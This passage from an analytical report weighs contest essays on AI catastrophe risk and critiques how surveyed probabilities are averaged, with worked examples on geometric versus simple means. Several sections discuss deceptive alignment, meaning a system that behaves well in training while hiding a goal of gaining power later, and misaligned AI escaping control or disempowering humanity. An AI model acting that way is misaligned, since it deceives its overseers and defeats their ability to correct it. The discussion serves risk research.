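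The essay also provides almost no evidence about how dangerous AI is. In its model, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because extinction and enormous wealth both discourage saving. The argument bears on only one of Carlsmith's six premises, Timelines.

Critics replied that an investor who expects transformative AI can't get rich by betting on higher interest rates. If the investor is right, the winnings arrive when everyone is dead or so wealthy that more money hardly matters. The bet pays off while money is still useful only if other people change their saving first, and moving world interest rates would take something like tens of millions of them. On this view, interest rates reflect what ordinary savers expect more than what the best-informed investors expect.

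Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accepted that the market might never correct itself if a hostile AI took over overnight, but thought this required both a very sudden takeover and a low opinion of markets. They also noted that someone who expects the world to end can gain by borrowing now, whether or not rates ever rise. That is true, but one person's borrowing doesn't move world interest rates.

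Another reply is that most investors didn't expect AGI soon, but it isn't clear why anyone should defer to them. Financial analysts rarely discussed AGI, and investors who did believe in it could buy shares in AI companies and chip makers instead of betting on bonds. A low interest rate may therefore accurately reflect what investors believed without showing that they had examined the question. I find this objection more damaging because it doesn't depend on how any particular trade pays off.

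Chow and colleagues offered their argument as one model to combine with others. They later turned it into an academic paper. Halperin discussed the economic evidence again on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*.

### Evolution and sudden jumps in ability

The other first prize went to Quintin Pope for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's general abilities that also breaks the methods keeping it aligned. Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, had supported the idea by pointing out that evolution shaped human brains slowly, and that humans then acquired science and technology in a tiny fraction of that time.

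Pope thought this jump had a cause that AI development lacks. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps for every step evolution takes. In most animals, nearly all learning is lost at death. Humans began passing some of it on through culture. Pope estimated that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

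AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. Pope argued that AI therefore has no comparable store of wasted learning that a small improvement could release.

He compared the evolutionary argument to a warning that new cars might explode because another company's cars had. In his analogy, that company had used landmines as hubcaps, so other car makers have nothing to learn from it except not to do the same.

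Pope also rejected the use of evolution to show that training can produce the wrong goals, a point Carlsmith had illustrated with sperm donation. People sometimes describe humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Pope argued that ancient and modern humans are more like two systems trained separately on different data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

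He gave no probability of catastrophe. He thought AI might advance very quickly, either by doing AI research or by collecting its own training data, but he expected alignment methods to keep working through such advances. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent improvements in AI capabilities, and predicted that none of the 88 combinations (own arithmetic) would interfere catastrophically. He urged people to test this prediction.

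In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz thought these two routes looked very much like human culture. In his view, AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems do roughly what people do when they teach their children. If many fast copies of an AI could work as well as human researchers, he saw no reason progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

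He also thought Pope's list of alignment methods did not address the concern, which is that methods everyone agrees work on current systems will fail on much more capable ones. He asked what we would have concluded if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. If that would have reassured us, then what actually happened must be at least some evidence for concern.

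In a comment under Mowshowitz's response, Pope restated the argument in terms of probability. The human jump is strong evidence for a general tendency towards such jumps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. He thought culture made the jump almost certain even without it.

The disagreement therefore depends on how sure Pope can be of his explanation. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 20% chance that such a general tendency exists, and assume that the tendency would have guaranteed the human jump. If the jump had an 80% chance of happening without the tendency, your estimate should rise only to 24%. If it had a 10% chance, your estimate should rise to 71% (own arithmetic, with invented figures). Pope's account of culture is a good reason to prefer the smaller change, but calling the jump "no evidence" would require certainty about a long and poorly recorded history.

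Even if Pope is entirely right, he has removed one argument for Alignment Difficulty without showing that the premise is false.

### Deceptive alignment, imitation and reference classes

David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* won second prize. Deceptive alignment is good behaviour with a hidden motive, as in the science AI example Carlsmith had given Garfinkel. For it to happen, the system has to have a goal beyond the current training exercise, understand that it is in training, and recognise that behaving well now will help it later. It also has to acquire the wrong goal before training gives it the right one.

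An argument against any of those steps counts against Carlsmith's third premise and addresses the story that worried him most. But a 1% chance of deceptive alignment doesn't mean a 1% chance that Alignment Difficulty is true, because trainers might also unknowingly reward small grabs for power by a system that never had a hidden plan. The estimate is also for deceptive alignment "by default", under ordinary training, so it wouldn't cover a developer who changed the training in a way that encouraged long-range scheming.

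Michael Cohen won a third prize for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which he later updated with Marcus Hutter. An imitation learner is trained to do what people would do, while a reinforcement learner is trained to get a high score by whatever means work. Few people would try to take over the world, so a system that copies people accurately should rarely try to.

Carlsmith's third premise is comparative, so it could be true even if imitation were perfectly safe. This could happen if companies wanted systems that go well beyond human ability and used riskier training to get them. Cohen's conclusion therefore matters most if imitation alone can produce AI useful enough to satisfy companies.

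In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors*, which won the other second prize, Zach Freitas-Groff looked for starting probabilities in reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar to the one being forecast. Unlike the essays on training, his essay bears on the later premises or the argument as a whole.

This approach avoids long chains of speculation, but someone still has to choose the cases. FRI's sceptics and worried participants had never agreed on which comparison to start from, and Chow and colleagues warned that suitable reference classes are hard to construct because transformative AI is so unprecedented.

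### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took Carlsmith's method further in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry that didn't win. They divided the arrival of AGI into ten conditional steps and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
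| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| The world massively increases its production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
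| All ten | 0.4% |

The product is a twenty-fifth of the lowest judge's probability (own arithmetic). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said it was also much lower than their intuition suggested. They trusted the product over their intuition because they set a very high bar for AGI and thought many uncertain things all had to go right.

Soares would presumably have blamed the number of steps, but the first three alone multiply to 3.8%, so the total would be below the judges' range even if the other seven were certain. AI good enough to pass those three might help people to design robots and build chip factories, but raising both of those steps to 90% would increase the total only to about 1.2%. For the total to reach 10%, the geometric mean of the ten estimates would have to be about 79%, compared with about 58% in the paper (own arithmetic).

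As of 2026, this forecast can't be scored for another 17 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" over the next two decades and gave substantially higher probabilities for dates after 2043, so rapid progress in AI doesn't refute the forecast. But it can change the probabilities of the early steps. A reader who now regards the first two steps as certain and accepts the other eight estimates should put the total at about 1.7%. Treating the step on the cost of running AGI as certain too would raise the total to about 10%, the bottom of the judges' range (own arithmetic).

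The forecast is therefore most vulnerable on cost and least vulnerable on robots, factories and political events, which depend on more than better software. The bar includes nearly all valuable work at human cost, so an AI that did every office job brilliantly but couldn't do physical work would not meet it. Such an AI could easily count as an APS system, which makes the paper weak evidence against Carlsmith's Timelines premise even if its forecast is correct.

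### What the judges made of it

Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays. They found some arguments much more convincing than others, and sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners.

Readers noticed that the winners were mostly more sceptical than Open Philanthropy and asked whether it had become less worried. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view on these questions, and that the essays together had not changed even the judges' views very much. He wasn't surprised that sceptics had won, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views.

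Several readers wanted to know which arguments had changed anyone's probability estimates, and by how much. The prizes don't show this without the judges' estimates from before and after they read the entries. A judge might have lowered an estimate by ten points after reading Pope, or might have admired the clarity of his writing without changing the estimate.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave FRI a $75,000 prize, 50% more than either first prize, for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which few participants had changed their minds. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's future research, but it hadn't funded the tournament specifically.

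## What happens if the disagreement is treated as uncertainty about each premise?

The typical estimate falls, because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Alex Bates demonstrated this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. He took 42 people's answers to a version of Carlsmith's premises, picked one answer per premise at random, multiplied them, and repeated this thousands of times. About half of the products were below 3%, even though the group's average answers multiply to 18.7%.

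Bates comes from health economics, where analysts often have to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost using uncertain numbers. His essay deals almost entirely with parameter uncertainty, meaning doubt about the numbers in a model whose steps you accept. He left most structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about the steps themselves, for a later essay.

### The Fermi paradox

Bates took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet astronomers see none. Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as how often stars form, how often life begins on a suitable planet, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most researchers use a single best guess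 for each factor.

Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show what this leaves out. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The expected number of civilisations is still 100 (own arithmetic), because a few galaxies with very many civilisations offset the empty ones.

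Bates found this easier to grasp through an example from Scott Alexander's discussion of the paper in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018). In the example, God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

Sandberg and colleagues then picked one published guess for each factor at random and multiplied them. Over many repetitions, the average result was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of results were below one. They concluded that anyone who takes the whole literature seriously should put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at roughly one in three. When they used their own judgment of the scientific uncertainty instead, the chance came to 52%. Both calculations treat the factors as independent.

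Bates thought Carlsmith's argument suited the same treatment because it also multiplies several very uncertain numbers, though he granted that the uncertainty about AI probably covers fewer orders of magnitude. Some readers doubted that the reasoning carries over, because the Drake equation gives a number of civilisations while Carlsmith's premises give a probability.

### The survey

Bates searched two online forums for arguments that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and put a probability on each. He found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), another forum user had pointed him to a spreadsheet of the reviewers' numbers.

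Froolow wanted to answer the Future Fund's question, which assumed that AGI arrives and set no deadline for the catastrophe, so he collected new answers. He dropped Timelines from the product of probabilities and added a step requiring that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022) asked for volunteers in October 2022. Of the 42 people who responded, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

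| Probability, assuming AGI and the steps above | All respondents | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| High-Impact Failures (AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage) | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages above | 18.7% | 29.6% |
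| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Apart from the products, these averages are geometric means of odds. Calculating one involves converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the odds of all *n* people, taking the *n*th root, and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives more weight than a simple mean to answers close to 0% or 100%. For example, answers of 50% and 99% average 91% this way, compared with 74.5% for the simple mean (own arithmetic).

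Bates considered the answers consistent because the product of the averaged answers, 18.7%, is close to the direct estimate of 23.2%. But when he later replied to a reader, he multiplied each person's own answers first, then averaged the products in the same way, and got only about 2.3%. On average, people's direct estimates were therefore about ten times what their own answers on the premises implied, a much larger gap than among Carlsmith's reviewers. A few people with very low answers could account for much of this gap.

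The experts were more worried than the group as a whole (29.6% versus 18.7%), and Bates attributed almost all of the difference to Disempowerment. But measured by ratio, that premise accounts for about 62% of the gap, and the added step about deliberate misuse for another 23% (own arithmetic). He suspected that the experts were more worried because people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend years studying it.

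The added step lowers everyone's product by more than a third, and it isn't strictly necessary for the catastrophe. One AGI could still escape control even if someone orders another to do something terrible. Bates added the step because he thought Carlsmith's premises didn't separate misuse from loss of control, but Carlsmith had already excluded misuse from his subject.

Bates was open about the survey's other flaws:

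- He didn't say whether to assume that no other catastrophe would destroy humanity first, and people made different assumptions. He thought this made the answers slightly too high on average.
- Respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant.
- They had to give single numbers, although some had more complicated views, such as thinking that a probability was either high or low but probably not in between.
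- Seven people expected AGI after 2070 and three expected it in 2070 exactly, while the Future Fund's question assumed that it would arrive by then. Their answers didn't differ significantly from the others'.

He also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because certainty has no finite odds. As a result, someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

In a comment on Froolow's request, survey respondent Thomas Kwa said the Disempowerment question didn't feel quite right. He had answered 70%, but he put the probability that a *sufficiently capable* misaligned AI would disempower humanity above 80%. He expected the first AGI to be too weak to do this unless progress was very fast, with stronger systems following over days or years. His answer therefore depended on whether the question meant the first system or any later one, an ambiguity Lifland had also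 criticised in Carlsmith's report. Bates acknowledged that his own model assumes people build only one AGI.

### Why a high answer can't make up for a low one

Bates followed Sandberg and colleagues' procedure:

1. For each of the six steps, put all the respondents' answers into a pool.
2. Draw one answer at random from each pool.
3. Multiply the six answers to get a synthetic point estimate.
4. Return the answers to their pools and repeat until there are 5,000 estimates.

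Each estimate combines answers from several real respondents into those of an imaginary one. If all 42 people answered every question, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations of answers, and only 42 of them come from a single person (own arithmetic).

The products are so often low because one low answer can reduce a product by more than one high answer can raise it. For example, six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one answer drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. That other answer would have to be 360%, which is impossible, to restore the original 4.7% (own arithmetic).

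A slightly larger example shows what this does to a whole set of products. Suppose an argument has three premises, and half the respondents give each premise 10% while the other half give it 90%. The simple average for every premise is 50%, and three of those multiply to 12.5%. Drawing the answers at random gives eight equally likely combinations (own arithmetic):

| Answers of 10% drawn | Combinations | Product |
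| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 72.9% |
| One | 3 | 8.1% |
| Two | 3 | 0.9% |
| Three | 1 | 0.1% |

Seven of the eight products are below 12.5%, although the answers on each premise are balanced around 50%. The simple mean of the eight is still exactly 12.5% because the remaining product is 72.9%. Their median is 4.5%, and their geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

Ten of Bates's 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of those gave two or more. Random mixing also spreads these low answers across more people, so at least 37% of the imaginary respondents would have at least one (this report's arithmetic, assuming that everyone answered every question). The method is appropriate only if people's answers on different premises are unrelated, and Bates called it "incredibly brittle" when they aren't.

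### The results

The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was about 1.6%. About 38% of the products fell in Bates's lowest risk band, and another 13% were above it but below 3%, the Future Fund's threshold for its largest prize. About 5% were 50% or higher.

Bates presents this lopsided distribution as evidence that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He considers the distribution more important than the 1.6% figure and thinks any single average would mislead people. He also points out that a pessimist could describe the same results differently, because anyone who learned that the risk was above 3% should expect it to be much higher than the average.

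The simple mean of the products was about 9.6%, so the products above 3% must average between 17% and 20% (own arithmetic). The mixing did not lower the simple mean, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products should be close to the product of the simple averages, which Bates calculated as 9.7%. The 9.6% and 1.6% figures therefore come from two ways of averaging the same simulations, and several readers objected to the one Bates chose for his headline.

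Bates didn't consider even 1.6% negligible. He wrote that he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to save a stranger if a doctor told him it carried that risk of death. He expected that most safety work worth doing before his essay would still be worth doing after it.

### How well the result holds up

Bates reran the simulation using only the 14 experts' answers. Between 35% and 40% of the products were then below 3%, down from about half, and the geometric mean rose.

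He also tried the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. He adapted them to the Future Fund's question by setting Timelines to 100% and multiplying the odds of the other answers by 1.5, so that a 40% answer became 50%. Again, 35–40% of the products were below 3%. He had chosen the multiplier to give the same overall risk as the fund's estimate, so the close match between the two averages isn't independent support. He admitted that the adjustment had no methodological justification. Low-risk products were again much more common than high-risk ones when he used the reviewers' numbers unchanged.

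Similarly, mixing the published answers of Carlsmith and the ten reviewers who answered at least five of the six premises would give products with a simple mean of about 5.5% and a geometric mean of about 1.4%. Leaving out Thorstad would raise the simple mean to 7.2% and the geometric mean to 4.2% (own arithmetic).

The most extreme answers in Bates's survey had a similarly large effect. At a reader's suggestion, he removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers on each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Disempowerment was then the only step whose answers still ranged over an order of magnitude. The distribution still leaned towards low risk, but extremely low products were much less common. Bates accepted that the influence of extreme answers was an important limitation he had overlooked.

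Bates checked whether his spreadsheet was producing the skew by itself by taking Carlsmith's six probabilities and varying each by no more than 1%. The products stayed close to Carlsmith's 5%, as they should when people almost agree. This is good evidence that he did the calculation correctly, but it doesn't show that people's disagreement is a good measure of how uncertain anyone should be.

Finally, he merged the steps he thought might be inseparable, such as Disempowerment and Catastrophe, leaving four. Products as low as one in a million disappeared, because they require several low draws. The geometric mean barely changed, because merging two steps keeps each person's answers to them together, and anyone who had given a low answer to either step now had a low answer to the merged one.

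None of these checks tests whether a catastrophe needs every step. Bates considered this the most important gap in his analysis and hoped the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project would fill it.

### Which premise separates low risk from high risk?

Bates compared simulations in which the risk was below 3%, which he called safe worlds, to those in which it was above 35%, which he called dangerous worlds. For each step, he plotted how often different answers appeared in the two groups. A step where the curves overlap, such as Incentives, does little to distinguish the groups. Alignment Difficulty helps more, because answers of 20% or less were common in the safe worlds and almost absent from the dangerous ones.

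In his analysis, the most informative steps were Disempowerment and deliberate misuse. Since misuse would be a disaster anyway, he recommended concentrating on Disempowerment, which he called containment, meaning whether people could stop a misaligned AI that already had some power. He wasn't consistent about this, though. In his conclusion he named Alignment Difficulty as the best early way to tell the two kinds of world apart.

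The curves are easy to misread, as he warned, because safe simulations are much more common than dangerous ones. About 51% of the simulations were below 3% (safe) and about 8% were above 35% (dangerous), so 87% of the simulations in these two groups were safe. A simulation with an answer twice as common among dangerous simulations as among safe ones would still have a 77% chance of being safe (own arithmetic).

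Bates also claimed that if we have at least a 60% chance of containing a power-seeking AI, we very likely live in a safe world. A 60% chance of containment means a 40% probability of Disempowerment. This nearly rules out his dangerous category, because the other five answers would have to multiply to at least 87.5% for the total to reach 35%. But it doesn't bring the risk below 3%, as his safe category requires. With the survey's average answers on the other five steps, the total would still be about 13% (own arithmetic), which falls between the two categories.

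### What Bates recommended to funders

Bates advised funders to prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, instead of a single strategy for a moderate risk. If the risk is high, it may be worth giving up much of AGI's economic benefit to avoid disaster. If it is low, governments could treat AGI much as they treat natural pandemics, by mostly trusting each other to be careful and committing huge resources if something goes wrong.

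In a reply to a reader, he compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. You then learn that houses wired by one bad local electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all the others have a 1% chance. It makes sense to find out who wired yours. If it was the bad electrician, you should replace the wiring or sell, and if it wasn't, you can save money on insurance.

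Similarly, he wanted funders to spend much more on finding out which kind of world we live in, and suggested that knowing this could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary safety infrastructure. This assumes there is something to find out. A householder can look up the electrician, but the simulated worlds are only combinations of people's answers, and even FRI's best crux would be expected to settle very little of the disagreement.

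Bates also wanted more research on the individual steps, especially containment, and less on when AGI will arrive. He thought people explaining the risk should focus on containment too, because the non-experts in his survey already agreed that alignment would be hard. He urged funders to commission more systematic studies of uncertainty, including comparisons of models with different steps.

He expected little to change for everyone else. Most people interested in AI risk already knew that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and 1.6% is within a factor of ten of the Future Fund's 15%.

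## Should a wide spread of answers lower the estimate?

A wide spread is not in itself a reason to lower the estimate. Bates's simulated products had a simple mean of 9.6%, and he got 1.6% only because he took their geometric mean of odds instead. His case for the Future Fund's prize depended on that choice, since 9.6% was too close to the fund's own 15% to earn anything.

### Averaging over possible worlds

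Bates described his simulations as worlds that we might live in. If they are, the only correct way to average their risks is to multiply the risk in each world by the chance that we live in it, then add up the results. This is the law of total probability, and it gives the simple mean when every world is equally likely.

On this reading, 1.6% is too low to be consistent with Bates's own distribution. The risk was above 35% in about 7.6% of the simulations. Even if it were zero in all the others, the overall risk would be at least 7.6% of 35%, or about 2.7%.

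Betting leads to the same answer. Suppose a bet pays you $80 if an event happens and costs you $20 if it doesn't. A coin toss has set the event's chance at either 1% or 49%, but you don't know which. Over 100 such bets, the event would happen about 25 times, and you would gain an average of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of only 9%, so someone who relied on it would expect to lose $11 per bet and would turn down a good offer (own arithmetic).

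The Fermi paradox is different because Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know the chance that the galaxy is empty, and the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that chance. In Carlsmith's argument, the number that varies is itself the chance of catastrophe. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is the average, 18%.

With independent draws, the simple mean can also be found without any simulation. Suppose one premise is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%, and a second is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 60%. Their averages are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. Now imagine 1,000 futures, with 250 in each of the four possible worlds (own arithmetic):

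| First premise | Second premise | Risk | Catastrophes in 250 futures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 10 |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 30 |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 40 |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 120 |

The total is 200 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 20% again. This works for any numbers, including six premises with 42 answers each. If the first premise's probability is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, and the second's *c* or *d*, the average over the four worlds is (*ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd*)/4, which equals (*a* + *b*)/2 × (*c* + *d*)/2. For Bates's survey it gives 9.7%, and he attributed the small difference from 9.6% to questions that some people skipped.

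So uncertainty about each premise leaves the overall estimate unchanged if the premises vary independently. The risk rises to 26% if they rise and fall together, so that only the first and last worlds in the table are possible, and falls to 14% if only the middle two are possible. A wide spread lowers the estimate only when a high probability for one premise tends to come with a low probability for another. The common causes that Carlsmith and Soares discussed, such as an incompetent civilisation, would mostly raise it.

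Bates conceded much of this, telling critics that he wasn't sure there was a principled reason to prefer either average here and had only a weak preference for the geometric one. He also pointed out that the Future Fund didn't require entrants to share its view of probability. But the fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds, and the simple mean over worlds is the right average for setting those.

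### Averaging forecasters

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's forecasts of the same event. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another, with inside information, says 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, and it would drop to about 0.3% if the second forecaster had said 0.01%. The simple mean is about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects the strength of the second forecaster's evidence.

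Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether you average people's probabilities before or after updating on the same evidence. Statisticians call this external Bayesianity. Suppose two people give an event 50% and 10%, and then both see evidence that should multiply anyone's odds by four. Their new probabilities are 80% and 31%. The geometric mean of odds gives 57% in either order, while the simple mean gives 63% if you average first and 55% if you update first (own arithmetic).

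There is evidence that the geometric mean is also more accurate. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of combining answers from 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the simple mean and the median, although some more complicated methods did better still. On 847 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, and the simple mean had 0.122 (lower is better). But the Metaculus comparison used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it can't show how to treat an answer of one in a million.

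The simple mean and the geometric mean of odds differ most when some answers are very small. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The simple mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% (own arithmetic), a difference that would rarely matter. But if the second expert says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in 95,000. A gamble that pays $500,000 if the event happens would then be worth about $5, so you would take a certain $10 instead. Yet if there is an even chance that the first expert is right, the gamble is worth about $25,000 (own arithmetic).

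People who defend the geometric mean as a default recommend the simple mean in cases like this one, where the estimates rest on assumptions that can't all be true and you don't know which set is correct. They prefer the geometric mean for considered forecasts by people who have already allowed for the chance that their assumptions are wrong.

No averaging formula is right for every case, because the best one depends on what each forecaster knows. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. So neither has the king, and the third player is certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts would be 50%.

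The case for the geometric mean doesn't fit Bates's simulated products very well, because each product combines answers from several people and so isn't anyone's considered forecast. If the aim is to pool what forecasters believe, it makes more sense to start from their own totals.

### Eight summaries of one survey

The same 42 people's answers give very different results depending on when the averaging happens and which average is used. All eight figures below assume that AGI arrives.

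| Method | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Direct estimates, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Each person's own product, simple mean | 17.3% |
| Simple mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Randomly mixed products, simple mean | 9.6% |
| Randomly mixed products without the most extreme answers, geometric mean of odds | about 7% |
| Each person's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
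| Randomly mixed products, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds appears at both ends of the table. When it is taken for each step, answers near 100% pull it above the simple mean. When each person's answers are multiplied together first, most of the products are near zero and pull it down.

Almost everyone in the survey put the overall risk above 1.6%. One reader told Bates that he therefore had to accept either that most respondents' answers on the steps were too high or that the risk was much greater than 1.6%. Bates said the answers were too high. He argued that respondents had given single numbers where they should have been uncertain, and that the uncertainty compounds at the low end. But a single probability already reflects a person's uncertainty. Someone torn between 20% and 80% should answer 50%, and replacing that answer with its two possibilities doesn't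 lower the average product.

Correlation between each person's answers explains much of the difference between 17.3% and 9.6%. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were worried, or unworried, about every step, and random mixing breaks up such sets of answers. In an extreme case, one person answers 10% to all six steps and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's answers together gives one in a million and 94%, with a simple mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random before multiplying gives a simple mean of 2.6% (own arithmetic).

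Bates called correlation between answers the strongest argument against his method. He found more of it in the survey than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment. He estimated that it might make his result too low by about half, and he thought an error of that size tolerable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. That may be fair if the question is whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. But multiplying each person's own answers together and taking the simple mean of the results gives 17.3%, which is higher than the Future Fund's 15%, so by that measure the survey gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate. Skipped questions may account for part of the difference.

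Whether to remove the correlation between a person's answers depends on where it comes from. If some people give low answers to every question out of temperament, mixing answers from different people could cancel a bias. But if their low answers come from a consistent picture of how AI will develop, mixing produces combinations of beliefs that don't fit together.

The other problem is that one extreme answer can noticeably lower the geometric mean. Suppose one of the 42 respondents changes a single answer from 1% to 0.0001%. Both answers mean "almost certainly not", and the simple mean for that step falls by only about 0.02 percentage points. But the geometric mean of the mixed products falls by about a fifth, from 1.6% to 1.3% (own arithmetic).

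The result rose to about 7% when Bates trimmed the extreme answers at both ends, because this removed the lowest answers. Removing the highest answers matters much less, since an answer of 99.9% has almost the same effect on a product as one of 95%. A team of professional forecasters had made a similar adjustment when estimating nuclear risk, leaving out the highest and lowest of seven forecasts at each step. The case for trimming is stronger in an open survey, where people may have misread a question or answered in a hurry.

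Bates wasn't sure that trimming was justified. He compared the steps to trials of cancer drugs, where the best estimate may be that a drug is 50% better than its rivals, but the data can't rule out that it is no better. He doubted that anyone understood AI risk more precisely than that. His comparison is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show that the two or three most extreme respondents have measured the uncertainty correctly.

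### Uncertainty between people and between worlds

Random mixing treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world, but either can exist without the other. One person might be certain that a fair coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 99% risk. Both would answer 50% in a survey. If everyone held the second view, the answers would show no spread, even though every respondent believed that we live in either a very safe world or a very dangerous one.

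This matters for Bates's advice to prepare separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds. You can describe a 10% risk as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. Under the second description, prevention could do the most good by changing whatever separates the two worlds, if people can influence it. Prevention can still look almost pointless under that description, because the outcome seems nearly settled in either world.

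The survey's probabilities don't show whether experts disagree about something that policy can change. Suppose a quarter of experts give Alignment Difficulty a probability near 0%, and the rest give it one near 100%. They may disagree about a fact of nature that no policy can change, or about who will be able to build AGI. If only a few rich companies can build it, each might easily afford an alignment team, but if anyone can, many developers won't have one. If the disagreement is about who can build AGI, a funder could try to keep the technology in the hands of developers who can make it safe.

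Bates agreed that deciding what to do would take a different kind of model. Building one would mean first naming the facts that separate safe worlds from dangerous ones, then asking people how likely those facts are and how much the risk depends on them. Those facts would probably affect several premises at once, so the answers on different premises shouldn't be combined as if they were independent.

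### Changing the structure of the argument

All these calculations assume that the steps are right. Several readers told Bates that his method makes the multiple-stage fallacy worse, because mixing lets each overly low answer reduce many products.

The standard remedy is to consider several models and give each a weight. Suppose you give 90% weight to Carlsmith's chain, which you think implies a risk of 1.6%, and 10% to a model like Soares's illustration, where survival requires several things to go right and the risk is 77.5%. Your overall estimate should then be about 9.2% (own arithmetic, with invented weights). Even defenders of the geometric mean would use the arithmetic mean here, because the models can't both be right. A little doubt about the argument's structure can therefore change the estimate more than refining the probabilities of its premises.

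Bates thought a different structure could also lower the specific risk he was estimating, for instance by making it more likely that things would go wrong through deliberate misuse first. He thought people who preferred another model should publish one with numbers. In response to this discussion, he narrowed some of his claims to catastrophes caused by AI that has escaped control.

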